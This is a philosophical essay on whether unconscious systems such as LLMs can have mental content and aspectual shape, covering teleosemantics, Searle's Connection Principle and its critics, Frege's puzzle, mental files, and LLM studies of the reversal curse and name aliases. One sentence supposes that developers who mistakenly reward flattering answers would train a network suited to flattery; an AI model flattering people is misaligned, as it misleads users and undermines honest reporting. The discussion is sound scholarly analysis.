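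*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes sceptics who deny that LLMs have mental content because they did not evolve, and so have not faced the right kind of selection pressures. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) regards teleosemantics' trouble with things that have no evolutionary history as particularly relevant to AI. But most teleosemanticists accept that learning can also create functions, and the sceptics' objection is hard to combine with that view. A child who learns to recognise horses doesn't leave more descendants each time she gets one right. If her brain states can acquire a function without natural selection acting on them, a network's lack of ancestors doesn't by itself show that its states can't.

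A better objection is that each step of training seems more like planning than selection. A heart has its function because of what earlier hearts *did*. In ordinary prediction training, the algorithm calculates what a small change to each weight *would* do to the loss on a batch of text, and then makes the changes that would lower it. A defender can reply that later steps would undo any change that turned out to raise the loss, so an arrangement that lasts does owe its survival to how well it works.

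Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, fits the evolutionary pattern better because it scores answers that the model has given. The model's past behavior then helps explain its current behavior. So if past success creates functions, the later stages of training are better candidates for creating them than the first stage, which uses far more text.

The usual account of functions doesn't require failure to hurt, so it doesn't support those who feel that nothing can really go wrong for a network because a high loss doesn't hurt it.

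### Does it matter that people chose the goal?

An LLM may acquire functions of its own in training, even though its designers choose the loss and the reward. A fuel gauge's function seems to belong to its designers, but selective breeding is a better comparison for training. Suppose a biologist wants bacteria that swim away from copper. She puts a copper solution in each dish, lets the bacteria that stay near it die, and breeds from those that escape. After many generations, the bacteria have an internal signal that makes them swim away from copper. The biologist chose the goal, but the signal now controls the behavior of bacteria that have no knowledge of her.

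Suppose someone mislabelled the bottle, and it contained zinc. The biologist intended the signal to indicate copper, but she has bred bacteria that detect zinc. If the signal has a function, it is surely to indicate zinc, because zinc killed the bacteria that lacked the signal. Her intentions explain why the experiment took place, but they don't determine what the signal is about. A fuel gauge is different, because its makers' intentions help determine what the needle means.

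The same seems to be true of networks. If a rater means to approve "Canberra" but clicks on "Sydney", the training still makes "Sydney" more likely. If developers try to reward honest answers but reward flattering ones instead, they will get a network whose states have been useful for flattery. So a designer's part in the training doesn't by itself make the network's intentionality derived. It would be derived if the states meant what they do only because the designer took them to mean it.

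A network trained on rewards from human raters might still be wrong by a standard of its own, even though the rewards depend on other people's thoughts. A dog that learns to tell when its owner is pleased has a state about her approval, and it doesn't borrow the content of that state from her. A network's state might likewise have the function of tracking what raters approve of. If it indicated approval when the raters disapproved, it would be wrong by a standard that came from the network's own training. But the state would be about the raters, not about Australia.

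## What is aspectual shape, and does it depend on consciousness?

A woman can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. She may never have heard of H₂O, or she may think it is a kind of bleach. The test of error can't separate these two ways of thinking. A mistake can help show whether a network is tracking what is true of Australia or what raters approve of, because the two differ whenever the raters are wrong. But water is H₂O, so the belief that the glass contains water is wrong exactly when the belief that it contains H₂O is wrong.

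Two mental states can be about the same thing yet differ in what Searle calls their aspectual shape. He argues that the aspects under which we perceive or think about a thing help make each state the one it is. Someone may recognise the Morning Star without knowing that they are looking at the Evening Star, although both are Venus. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris likewise differs from the belief that the tallest iron structure built in France before 1900 is in the French capital. Perception has aspectual shape too, since anyone who sees a car sees it from some point of view and as having a certain shape and colour.

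Searle adds that the aspect must matter to the agent. Many descriptions of what is in the woman's glass are true, but she wants it as water. If someone offers her a bottle labelled "H₂O", she may refuse it.

### Frege's puzzle

The German logician Gottlob Frege used the example of the two stars in 1892 to raise a puzzle about names. "The Morning Star is the Morning Star" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" is true. If a name contributed only the object it stands for, both sentences would mean that Venus is Venus. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, which is the object, and a sense, which is the way the name presents the object. The sense of "the Morning Star" might be the bright light seen before sunrise, and the sense of "the Evening Star" the bright light seen after sunset.

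Senses also explain why the choice of name matters when we report what people think. Venus is about 12,000 kilometres across whichever name we use for it. But suppose Tom sees Venus at dawn and believes that the Morning Star is above the church. He doesn't know that it is also the Evening Star. If we report that Tom believes the *Evening* Star is above the church, most people would say we have got him wrong. Philosophers call a context intensional, spelled with an s, if swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Frege explains this by saying that a name after "believes that" stands for its usual sense instead of its usual reference, so swapping the names changes what we are talking about.

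Intensionality, though, is a feature of sentences, whereas aspectual shape is a feature of states. Some intensional sentences have nothing to do with minds. It is necessary that eight is greater than seven, but it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven, since the solar system might have had only six. We also use intensional language about things that may have no thoughts. We say that a chess program wants to take the queen, not that it wants to take the piece with the chipped base, even if they are the same piece. So the way we describe a machine can't show that its states have aspectual shape. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, accordingly says only that having an aspectual shape is in some ways like being intensional.

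### The Connection Principle

Searle thinks a state can have an aspectual shape only through its connection with consciousness. His Connection Principle is that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible, in principle, to consciousness. He defends it in chapter 7 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* and earlier in "Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science" (Searle 1990). He objects to the practice in cognitive science of explaining language and vision by mental rules that nobody could become aware of.

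He compares your belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with the fatty sheaths around your nerve fibres. Most of the time you are conscious of neither, and your mental life depends on both, but only the belief is mental. Searle asks what makes the difference. His answer takes six steps in the article and seven in the book, where they run as follows:

1. Intrinsic intentionality is different from as-if intentionality, and only the intrinsic kind is mental.
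2. Unconscious intentional states have intrinsic intentionality. When we say that a sleeping man believes Denver is the capital of Colorado, we mean it literally.
3. Intrinsic intentional states always have aspectual shape, whether or not they are conscious.
4. Nobody can completely characterise an aspect in terms of behavior or neurophysiology.
5. While a state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except neurophysiology.
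6. So an unconscious intentional state is one that could be a conscious thought or experience.
7. So what exists while the state is unconscious is a feature of the brain that is capable of causing conscious thoughts.

(The claim about aspectual shape is the second step in the article, so the later steps have numbers one lower there.)

The argument depends most on step 4. Searle defends it first for behavior. Whatever the woman does to get water, she also does to get H₂O. We could ask her whether she wants water and whether she wants H₂O, but her "yes" and "no" would not settle what she means by the two words. He then argues the same for the brain. Suppose a "brain-o-scope" could show us that she wants water and not H₂O. We would still have to infer this from the firing of her neurons, using some law that connects such firings with such desires, because a description of the neurons alone would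 not mention the aspect.

This seems to produce a contradiction. The sleeping man's belief has an aspect, but only neurons are there, and Searle holds that there are no aspects at the level of neurons. He answers that the belief has its aspect because of the conscious thought it can cause. He compares this to calling a substance bleach. Bleach in a cupboard isn't whitening anything, but its chemistry gives it the power to do so. A belief keeps its power to cause conscious thought even if brain damage or repression prevents it from ever becoming conscious, just as bleach keeps its power to whiten when a jammed cap traps it in the bottle. Searle calls unconscious states that have this power to cause conscious thought "shallow unconscious". He concludes that no intentional state is "deep unconscious", meaning inaccessible to consciousness even in principle.

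### From "not described" to "not there"

Step 4 could mean that descriptions of neurons leave out aspects, or that neurons don't constitute aspects. Prata, in *O problema da forma aspectual na concepção de Searle sobre o inconsciente*, finds both claims in Searle, who sometimes writes that we can't completely characterise aspects in objective terms and sometimes that aspects don't exist at the neural level. Searle needs the second, stronger claim, because if neurons can constitute an aspect that neural descriptions leave out, then the sleeping man's neurons may give his belief its aspect without consciousness.

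The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one. Suppose a physicist lists the speed of every molecule in a kettle and never uses the word "hot". A reader who didn't know what heat is would need a law connecting heat with the speed of molecules to tell from the list that the water was hot. But the water needs nothing besides fast molecules to be hot. Similarly, Searle's brain-o-scope example shows that we would need an inference to get from neurons to aspects, which is a fact about us. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, likewise suspects that Searle has confused claims about what exists with claims about what we can know.

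Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, sharpens the objection, although he believes the Connection Principle is true. Searle must hold that the neural facts about the sleeping man are not sufficient for his belief to have an aspect. Ludwig asks what "sufficient" means. If Searle means that the neural facts don't logically entail the aspect, they might still produce it by a law of nature, in which case we need not look for a link with consciousness.

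If Searle means that neural facts don't produce aspectual shape, he can't mean all neural facts, because he says that they are "always causally sufficient for any set of mental facts", and because our conscious thoughts would then have no aspectual shape either. So he must mean that only the neural facts behind *unconscious* states don't produce it, which assumes what he set out to prove.

Searle replied to similar objections that specifying a state's neural features doesn't specify its aspect. Ludwig points out that this is also true of waking thoughts. When the woman consciously thinks of water, a list of her neurons and their firings doesn't specify whether she is thinking of it as water or as H₂O. Searle doesn't conclude that her conscious thought lacks an aspect, because he thinks that the mental is neurophysiology at a higher level. So he needs a further reason to think that her brain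 has no such higher-level feature while she is asleep.

Kurthen and Linke (1995) argue that Searle conflates three senses of "ontology", which concern whether something is a fact, what distinguishes it from other things, and whether it is present in experience. A man in dreamless sleep is not experiencing anything about Denver, but something in his brain may distinguish his belief about Denver from his other beliefs.

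The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman, in a comment printed alongside Searle's reply to his critics, suggests that the brain might construct the aspect only when it retrieves a memory, just as a computer gives the text on a disc margins and lines only when displaying it. This gives Searle only limited support, because the disc must still store something different for "water" and for "H₂O", or the computer couldn't display the right word. Similarly, the sleeping woman's brain must contain something that will lead her to think of water and not of H₂O when she wakes up thirsty. Searle doesn't give a good reason for denying that this is the aspect.

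### Which states could become conscious?

Searle once described his argument as "explanatory though not demonstrative", so perhaps he could give up the proof and offer the principle as the best explanation of how unconscious states have aspects. The principle would then have to specify which unconscious states have them, and that depends on what "in principle" means.

Requiring only that it be possible for the state to be conscious is too weak. Kriegel points out that in the broadest sense it may be possible for an amoeba to be conscious, but we learn nothing about actual amoebas from that. He suggests reading the principle as requiring that the laws of psychology allow the state to be conscious.

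Searle discusses a harder case. Suppose everyone who wants water has a certain configuration in the brain, but we discover some people who have it and look for water as we do, yet can't become conscious of wanting it. Nothing is wrong with them; their brains are just built that way. Searle insists that their desire is still accessible in principle, because the configuration can cause the conscious desire and something blocks that effect in these people.

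In his commentary on Searle, Ned Block uses this answer against him. In many dialects of English, the "ng" in "finger" is hard and the "ng" in "singer" is soft. Speakers seem to follow a rule, because they can extend the pattern to new words. If they learn that "to bling" is to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", with a soft "ng". Nobody is aware of applying this rule, and Searle denies that we follow it. On his view, neurons produce a useful pattern of speech without representing any rule. Block calls the people in this example the Less Conscious People, and asks us to imagine some More Conscious People too.

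Suppose that the More Conscious People have the same brain state as we do when they apply the rule but, unlike us, are conscious of applying it. They stand to us as we stand to the Less Conscious People, so if the Less Conscious People have a blocked desire for water, then we have blocked knowledge of the rule. We could tell a similar story about anything that cognitive scientists postulate, and the Connection Principle would then exclude nothing.

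Searle might answer that there are no More Conscious People, but the people in his own example are imaginary too. And if the Less Conscious People want water only because other people have the same configuration and are conscious of it, they would stop wanting water if everyone else died. A better answer would distinguish removing a blockage from adding a new connection. Water will flow through a blocked pipe once it is cleared, but a pipe that was never connected to the tank needs more than clearing. But the Less Conscious People seem to be like the unconnected pipe, because Searle says that nothing is wrong with them and that this is how their brains are constructed.

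Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, also have trouble finding a version of the principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. Suppose a pill made us conscious of all the processes by which we learn and use language. We could then discover the rules of grammar by asking people. Linguists' theories don't rule out such a pill, so linguists can agree that the rules *could* be conscious.

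It also doesn't help to say that a rule of the same type must sometimes be conscious, since linguists regularly think consciously about rules of grammar. For Fodor and Lepore, the principle threatens linguistics only if it means that the particular event in a particular child's brain could itself have been conscious.

That version is hard to defend, because becoming conscious may turn a state into a different kind of state. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses tend to have the right first letter and the right number of syllables, so the word is already having some effect. When it comes to you, its effects are very different. If this difference makes remembering the word a different kind of state, the state you were in before could not itself have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical. They also complain, more generally, that Searle doesn't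 explain *why* intentionality should depend on consciousness, rather than on "relative humidity or time of day".

### Is an unconscious belief really a belief?

Searle has a reply to the technical objection. Step 7 requires only that the unconscious state can *cause* a conscious thought, and a cause need not be the same thing as its effect. In his 1994 reply, *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious*, Searle rejects the picture of a mental state as one object that is sometimes conscious and sometimes unconscious. He writes, "Talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system."

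The reply raises a new problem, because it isn't clear that the power to cause a thought makes something a mental state. González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, points out that a seed has the power to produce a tree, even if drought may stop it, but we don't call the seed an unconscious tree. He also distinguishes adjectives like "red" in "red shirt", which describe a kind of shirt, from adjectives like "false" in "false diamond", which tell us that the thing isn't a diamond. Searle wants "unconscious belief" to work like "red shirt", since he holds that the sleeping man literally believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. But if the sleeping man has only neurons with the power to cause that thought, "unconscious belief" seems to work more like "false diamond".

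Searle could say that we call a state a belief *because* it has this power, and that nobody has a better use for the word. That seems reasonable for an inactive belief, but less convincing for an unconscious state that is affecting what somebody does.

Suppose a man unconsciously hates his father, an example Searle himself uses. The man doesn't know that his father is also the anonymous donor who paid for the local library. He is rude to his father at dinner, and the next day he praises the donor in a speech. To explain this, we have to say he hates the man as his father and not as the donor. The aspect affects how he behaves at dinner, while the hatred is unconscious. Prata argues that because unconscious states have a causal role, the aspect in such cases must be present independently of consciousness, and so must exist objectively in the brain.

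Searle could reply that the man's neurons cause the rudeness, and that we pick out those neurons by the conscious hatred they could produce. But then the aspect doesn't explain his rudeness at dinner. This fits badly with step 2, which Searle supports by saying that attributions of unconscious states lose their explanatory power if we don't take them literally.

### The water-seeking zombie

Searle's discussion of zombies might support step 4 in another way. A zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves as we do but is never conscious. If the Connection Principle is true, a zombie can't have any intentional states, but one might object that a zombie with such states seems possible.

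Searle answers by imagining that we build a zombie that seeks water. He asks what would make it true that the zombie seeks water *as water* and not as H₂O. We could program it to say that it wants water and doesn't want any H₂O, but then we would have to ask what makes it true that the zombie means by these words what we do.

Here he borrows an argument from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is trying to translate an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but whenever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate the local word for "same". If she takes it to mean "part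 of the same animal as", the answers will fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

Quine thought this applied to everyone. Searle thinks it applies only to zombies, because we plainly do mean rabbits by "rabbit". He argues that since behavior can't determine what a creature means, and our meanings are determinate, something other than behavior must determine them, and he holds that this requires consciousness. A zombie has only its behavior, so there is no fact about its aspects. For Searle, this means that it has no aspects, and so no intentionality.

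But the zombie's builders could inspect its interior as well as its behavior. They might find that it uses one internal store of information when looking for taps and another when answering questions about chemistry. To show that such a difference couldn't amount to a difference of aspect, Searle would have to rely on step 4, which the zombie was supposed to support. Several theories try to explain aspects without consciousness, and *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) answers him with Millikan's account of functions. Quine's argument is a problem for some of these theories because, as Kriegel notes, the causal and biological relations between a brain and rabbits also hold between that brain and undetached rabbit parts.

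Searle's last inference is also too quick. Even if nothing settles whether the zombie seeks water or H₂O, something may still settle that it isn't seeking gin. Bergman made a similar point about the frog. Kriegel discusses a fish that flees from a whale. Perhaps nothing determines whether the fish detects a whale or undetached whale parts, but it would flee in either case, so we can explain its flight without deciding. Kriegel considers saying that the fish's state has informational content but no genuinely intentional content, because it lacks an aspect. That is a reasonable way to use the words, but a zombie could still have states that carry information about water and explain where it goes.

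Fodor and Lepore agree that it is plausible at first sight that zombies can't have intentional states. They think psychologists needn't worry about this, because the people whose unconscious states psychologists study are conscious at least some of the time. Someone who attributes thoughts to a machine that is never conscious can't give the same answer.

### Does consciousness explain aspects?

If neither behavior nor neurons can determine that a creature wants water and not H₂O, we should ask how consciousness does it. The philosopher David Rosenthal, another of the commentators on Searle's article, had argued in 1986 that consciousness seems central to the mind only because it is so basic to knowing our own mental states. How we know a thing is often a poor guide to what it is. Suppose the man finally realises that he hates his father. He would naturally say that he has found out whom he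 hated all along, not that his hatred has only now acquired an object. If so, the hatred already had its aspect, and he only learned what it was by becoming conscious of the hatred.

Block thinks the answer depends on what Searle means by "conscious". In one sense, a state is conscious if we can reason with it and report it. Consciousness in this sense can't be what gives a state its aspect, because two states could have the same aspect even if we could reason with and report only one of them.

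In another sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to see red. Block thinks this is probably what Searle means, but doubts that Searle can then show that the states he excludes are unconscious. In one experiment, people wore headphones that played a different program in each ear and attended to only one. They could say little about the other program except, for instance, whether the voice was male or female, yet it affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the program they were following. Block asks how Searle knows that there was nothing it was like to understand the unattended program. It may also be that there is something it is like to be in a state only because we can reason with it and report it. In that case, the state could have its aspect before it became conscious.

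Searle replied that by consciousness he means the awareness or sentience that begins when we wake up and lasts until we fall into a dreamless sleep, and he counts dreams as well. He doesn't recognise the sense that has to do with reasoning and reporting. He thinks Block confuses being unconscious of something with not paying attention to it. A driver on "automatic pilot", he argues, must be dimly conscious of the road, or the car would crash. Searle may be right about the driver, but he still has to explain how awareness in his sense makes a thought be about water rather than H₂O.

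Kriegel, who is sympathetic to the view that intentionality depends on consciousness, puts this point as a dilemma. When someone consciously thinks about rabbits, what makes the thought about rabbits rather than rabbit stages? If it is some subtle natural relation between her brain and rabbits, there seems to be no reason why an unconscious state couldn't stand in that relation too. If it isn't natural, it is supernatural, which few philosophers would accept.

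Searle would probably say that Kriegel has left out an option. He regards consciousness itself as a natural, biological feature of brains, and one that an unconscious state can't have. This avoids the dilemma but explains little about how consciousness makes a thought determinate. Perhaps thinking of rabbits feels different from thinking of rabbit stages, and that difference settles which of them a thought is about. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold a view of this kind. Searle's argument from aspects doesn't establish it, and without something like it he has only the conviction that our conscious thoughts are determinate.

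### An unconscious machine

Suppose an LLM that isn't conscious writes, "I want water, but I don't want any H₂O." On Searle's view, the sentence presents water under one aspect and not another because English speakers use the words that way, and the model's activations have no aspects. Training the model to give better answers about water would make no difference, because we could interpret the new answers in more than one way too. Finding one pattern of activations for "water" and another for "H₂O" wouldn't help either, because researchers would still have to infer an aspect from the activations, just as they would have to infer one from brain activity with Searle's brain-o-scope.

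All of this depends on step 4, so it is no more secure than the argument about the sleeping man. If an aspect can consist of neural facts that neural descriptions leave out, it might also consist of facts about a network that a list of its activations leaves out. Someone who knew for certain that an LLM was unconscious couldn't conclude from Searle's argument that it has no thoughts. They would first have to show that nothing in the network could serve as an aspect.

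The Connection Principle also doesn't determine which machines are conscious. If a machine were conscious some of the time, its unconscious states would have aspectual shape whenever they could cause the right conscious thoughts.

The puzzle about blockages would then return. Suppose engineers add a component to an unconscious machine, and from then on it consciously thinks of water whenever it is in a certain state, W. It was often in W before they added the component, and W sent it to the tap then too. If the lack of the component only blocked W from consciousness, W was already a thought about water, and the unconscious machine had intentional states. If the component created a new connection, W was not a thought about water before. But then the Less Conscious People, whose brains also lack a connection to consciousness, don't want water either, and Searle says they do.

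## Can a system without consciousness represent things under aspects?

An unconscious machine could represent water under an aspect only if something in it made seeking water different from seeking H₂O. Philosophers have made three main proposals for what this could be, none of which requires consciousness. The machine might have two inner symbols for the same stuff, it might draw different conclusions from "this is water" than from "this is H₂O", or it might respond to some of the stuff's properties and not to others.

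### Two symbols for one thing

According to Jerry Fodor, thinking consists of operations on a "language of thought", a system of symbols in the brain that combine much as words do in a sentence. On his view, the woman who wants water and not H₂O has two mental symbols for the same stuff, and her desire involves only one of them. The symbol for H₂O has parts, including one for hydrogen, so nobody could have it without being able to think about hydrogen. A machine can also have two symbols for one thing, just as a library catalogue can list Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens as different authors.

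But a difference in symbols may be only a difference in vehicles, like the difference between "It is raining" and "il pleut". A computer that stores two copies of one of these sentences doesn't represent the rain under two aspects. So Fodor needs a rule for when two items count as different symbols. A natural rule is that they are different if the system treats them differently. But then the system's use of the symbols explains the aspect at least as much as the symbols do.

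### Different conclusions

On role-based theories, the aspect of a thought depends on its inferential role, which is the conclusions a thinker would draw from it and the evidence that would lead her to it. If the woman thinks H₂O is a kind of bleach, she will conclude from "This is H₂O" that she shouldn't drink it, and from "This is water" that she can. That explains why she refuses the bottle. A machine can have states that lead to one another in this way whether or not it is conscious.

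It is hard to say which inferences count. If all of them do, the woman thinks of water under a new aspect whenever she learns something about it, such as that it expands when it freezes, and probably no two people ever think of it under the same aspect. If only some count, the theory needs a principle for choosing them, and nobody has found one that most philosophers accept.

Saul Kripke described a case that raises a different problem, in which a man knows only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator and knows only the same about Tully. He would draw the same conclusions from either name. But he can wonder whether Cicero was Tully (he was), though he can't seriously wonder whether Cicero was Cicero. Fodor can say that the man has two symbols, but on a role-based theory almost nothing distinguishes the symbols except that there are two of them.

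The two accounts therefore seem to work best together. A thinker who has two ways of thinking about one object keeps two stores of information about it, and usually draws on only one at a time. Many philosophers call such a store a mental file.

### Sensitivity to some properties

Shani (2009), in *Representation and aspectual shape*, argues that to represent a thing under an aspect is to represent it as having some of its properties and not others. One of his examples is the novelist Romain Gary, who won the Goncourt Prize under the name Émile Ajar. A reader could believe that Ajar, supposedly a mysterious young writer, had won the prize without believing that Gary, an established older writer, had won it. Shani also argues that neither symbols nor inferences can explain aspects unless aspects are already present in perception.

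Shani thinks that most theories of content can't explain this selectivity because they assume what he calls input extensionalism: if two things occupy the same place and time, no information that reaches the senses can distinguish them. A tomato's redness and roundness are in the same place at the same time, so on this assumption perception delivers only the bare tomato. He finds the assumption in Quine and Fodor, among others, and claims that causal, teleosemantic and role-based theories all share it.

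If the senses deliver only bare objects, aspects must come from inside the system. Shani thinks the most promising suggestion is that they are innate, but he argues against it with a dilemma. If evolution favoured fine distinctions because they helped animals deal with their surroundings, then something in those dealings corresponded to the distinctions, and a sense organ could in principle evolve to detect it. This contradicts the assumption that the senses deliver only bare objects. If the distinctions instead evolved for some unrelated reason, they have no value as representations.

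This argument gives too little attention to learning. Tom sees Venus in the east at dawn and in the west at dusk. The light reaches him at different times and from different directions, so even someone who accepts input extensionalism can explain why Tom ends up with two files. The tomato isn't much of a problem either. A sensor that responds to red will respond to a red cube and not to a green ball, so we can tell that the tomato's redness set it off, not its roundness. Shani's objection is strongest for properties that always occur together. Any triangle with equal sides also has equal angles, so no triangle could show which of the two a detector was detecting. We would have to look inside the detector to see whether it measured sides or angles.

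His own proposal draws on the psychologist James J. Gibson, who held that animals perceive what their surroundings offer them, which he called affordances. A lizard perceives a crevice as a place to hide, and a person perceives a knee-high surface as a seat. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the object, since a small stool can be a seat for a child but not for an adult. Gibson also thought of perception as active, so exploring an object can reveal a property that no single view does. For example, a round plate usually projects an ellipse onto the eye, but as you move around the plate, the ellipse changes in a way that only a round plate would produce.

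To get from perception to thought, Shani uses Mark Bickhard's theory of interactivism, on which a system represents its surroundings by indicating to itself what it could do in them. This doesn't require consciousness. Shani agrees with Searle that aspects exist only for something with a point of view, but he thinks very simple organisms have one, because each has a particular body, situation and set of needs. A robot vacuum cleaner that treats a chair as an obstacle when sweeping and as a landmark when finding its way home might then represent the chair under two aspects, if it has a point of view at all.

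The account is better suited to the lizard than to the woman, because anything she can do with water she can also do with H₂O. Shani could reply that her states differ in what they *indicate* she can do, since her state for H₂O indicates poisoning and her state for water indicates a drink. That seems right, but it makes the action-based account look much like a role-based one in which actions are among the conclusions.

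### A program with two files

In a toy example, two simple programs store facts about the sky and answer questions about them. One has separate, unlinked files labelled "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the Greek names for the Evening Star and the Morning Star. The other has a single file with both labels. We enter ten facts about Venus, six under "Hesperus" and four under "Phosphorus". Then we ask about each fact once under each name, for a total of 20 questions.

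The one-file program answers all 20 questions, while the two-file program answers 10 and replies "I don't know" to the rest. For example, if we have told the two-file program that Hesperus is covered in cloud, it says so when we ask about Hesperus but not when we ask about Phosphorus. If we also type in that Hesperus has a moon and Phosphorus has none, the one-file program can detect a contradiction, but the two-file program accepts both sentences, as Tom might.

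If we then type "Hesperus is Phosphorus," the one-file program gains no information, but the two-file program merges its files and can now answer all 20 questions. This difference reproduces Frege's puzzle in a few lines of code, and nobody thinks either program is conscious.

A third program shows how this test can mislead. It has one file, labelled "Hesperus", and it discards any sentence containing a name it doesn't recognise, unless the sentence gives that name as another label for the file. It also fails to report that Phosphorus is covered in cloud, but only because it lacks a label. It has no second way of presenting Venus. When we tell it that Hesperus is Phosphorus, it adds the label to its file and can then report its six stored facts under either name.

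| Program | Correct answers before we state the identity | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One file with both labels | 20 | 20 |
| Two files | 10 | 20 |
| One file with a label missing | 6 | 12 |

So a system can fail when we swap one name for another without having two modes of presentation. It should also have information under each name that it can use, and learning that the names belong to the same thing should bring the information together. (Two files don't even need two names. Kripke imagined a man who hears about Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman, and doesn't realise that they are the same person.)

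Searle would say the two-file program has only as-if aspects. But the files are separate in the program itself, not just in our description of it. Someone who knew no English or astronomy could trace the code and find that information entering one file never reaches the other. Tracing the code wouldn't show that the files are about Venus, however. They may be about Venus only because we use the names that way, so the program could pass the test of aspect without having original intentionality.

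### The reversal curse

Researchers have to find out what an LLM links together, because it has no labelled files they can open. The best-known failure to make such a link is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues discovered (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) by training models on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked with the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked with the name. When the name came first in training, the model was no more likely to produce the right name from a description than a random name.

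GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a celebrity's parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This result is less clear because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

A model trained on sentences that gave Daphne Barrington's name before her description had nothing stored under the description, so it was more like the program with the missing label than a system that represented her under one aspect and not another. In one way it did worse than that program, which could use the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" to repair its file. The model was trained on 30 versions of a sentence identifying Barrington as the director, and still couldn't produce her name when given the description. With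 such a sentence in the prompt, models made the inference easily. A student who can translate French words into English but not English words into French has a similar gap, and we wouldn't explain it by saying that she thinks of the words under different aspects.

Later work has shown that the curse isn't inevitable. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, largely overcame it by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced it without reversed text. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, and a one-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct reversals to 50%. Since these sentences contain no information about whom Alice married, the model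 had lacked a link rather than the fact itself.

A person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics and about the centre of the French Revolution will connect both with Paris. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a network fails to make this kind of connection when an entity is the subject of one sentence and the object of another, because it forms its representation of the subject in its lower layers and of the object in its upper layers.

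To test the idea, they gave networks a single symbol for each person instead of a name made of several tokens. The networks then learned to reverse new facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranked first and a right answer in second place scores ½. So networks of this kind can learn reversal, at least when someone has already given each person a single symbol.

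Wang and Sun also describe an opposite fault, in which similar names make a network mix up different people. Let *a* and *b* be its states for two people, and let α and β list how active the units are that produce those states. If *L* is the loss and η the size of a training step, the step changes *a* by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The last term comes from what the network is learning about the *other* person. It disappears if α·β is zero. If ‖α‖² is 10 and α·β is 2, what the network learns about the other person counts a fifth as much as what it learns about this one, so the network mixes up information about the two people.

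Even a model that can answer in both directions may not have a single file. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of sentences during training and made models restore them. For the invented celebrities, reversals rose from near zero to 45% in one type of model and 86.4% in another. If the researchers never hid the first name in the sentence, the success rate stayed at zero. When they compared the models' internal states, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the step from one to the other had no distinctive direction that a simple probe could recognise. The models seem to have stored the fact twice. (There could still be a more complicated link that such a probe would miss.)

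The two-file program would also answer all 20 questions if we entered every fact under both names. To show that it has two files, we would have to enter an eleventh fact under only one name and ask about it under the other.

### Other names for the same person

The benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) includes a test of this kind. Researchers edit a model so that it gives a new answer about, say, the Helen Sawyer Hogg Telescope, then check whether it gives the same answer about "HSHT", another name for the telescope.

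More evidence comes from facts that models learned in ordinary training. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took pairs of names from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from one name to another. They asked 13 LLMs the same questions under both names in 15,888 pairs. Pythia-12B answered that David Guetta was a DJ but that Jack Back, his pseudonym, was an actor. It also answered that the footballer José García Castro played baseball, but gave the right sport when the question used the name Pepillo II. Spelling changes made little difference, but initials and other quite different names often changed whether the answer was right.

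These failures could come from separate files or from missing labels. If Pythia had no information about Jack Back, "actor" was only a guess. The Pepillo example is better evidence of a second file, because the model gave the right answer under the less official name. But "soccer" is a plausible guess for someone called Pepillo II, so it would help to test what other facts the model could produce about him.

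Nishida and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy under a name depends only on how often that name occurs in its training text, as it should if the model stored information separately for each name. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between accuracy and how often the text mentions the person under any name was 0.14, controlling for the frequency of the particular name. The correlation with the particular name's frequency was 0.07, controlling for the person's. Both are small, but they suggest that training text using one name somewhat improves accuracy under others. Pythia did only modestly better than chance when asked directly whether two names referred to the same thing. The 13 models tested were mostly small, and the results may not hold for the largest systems.

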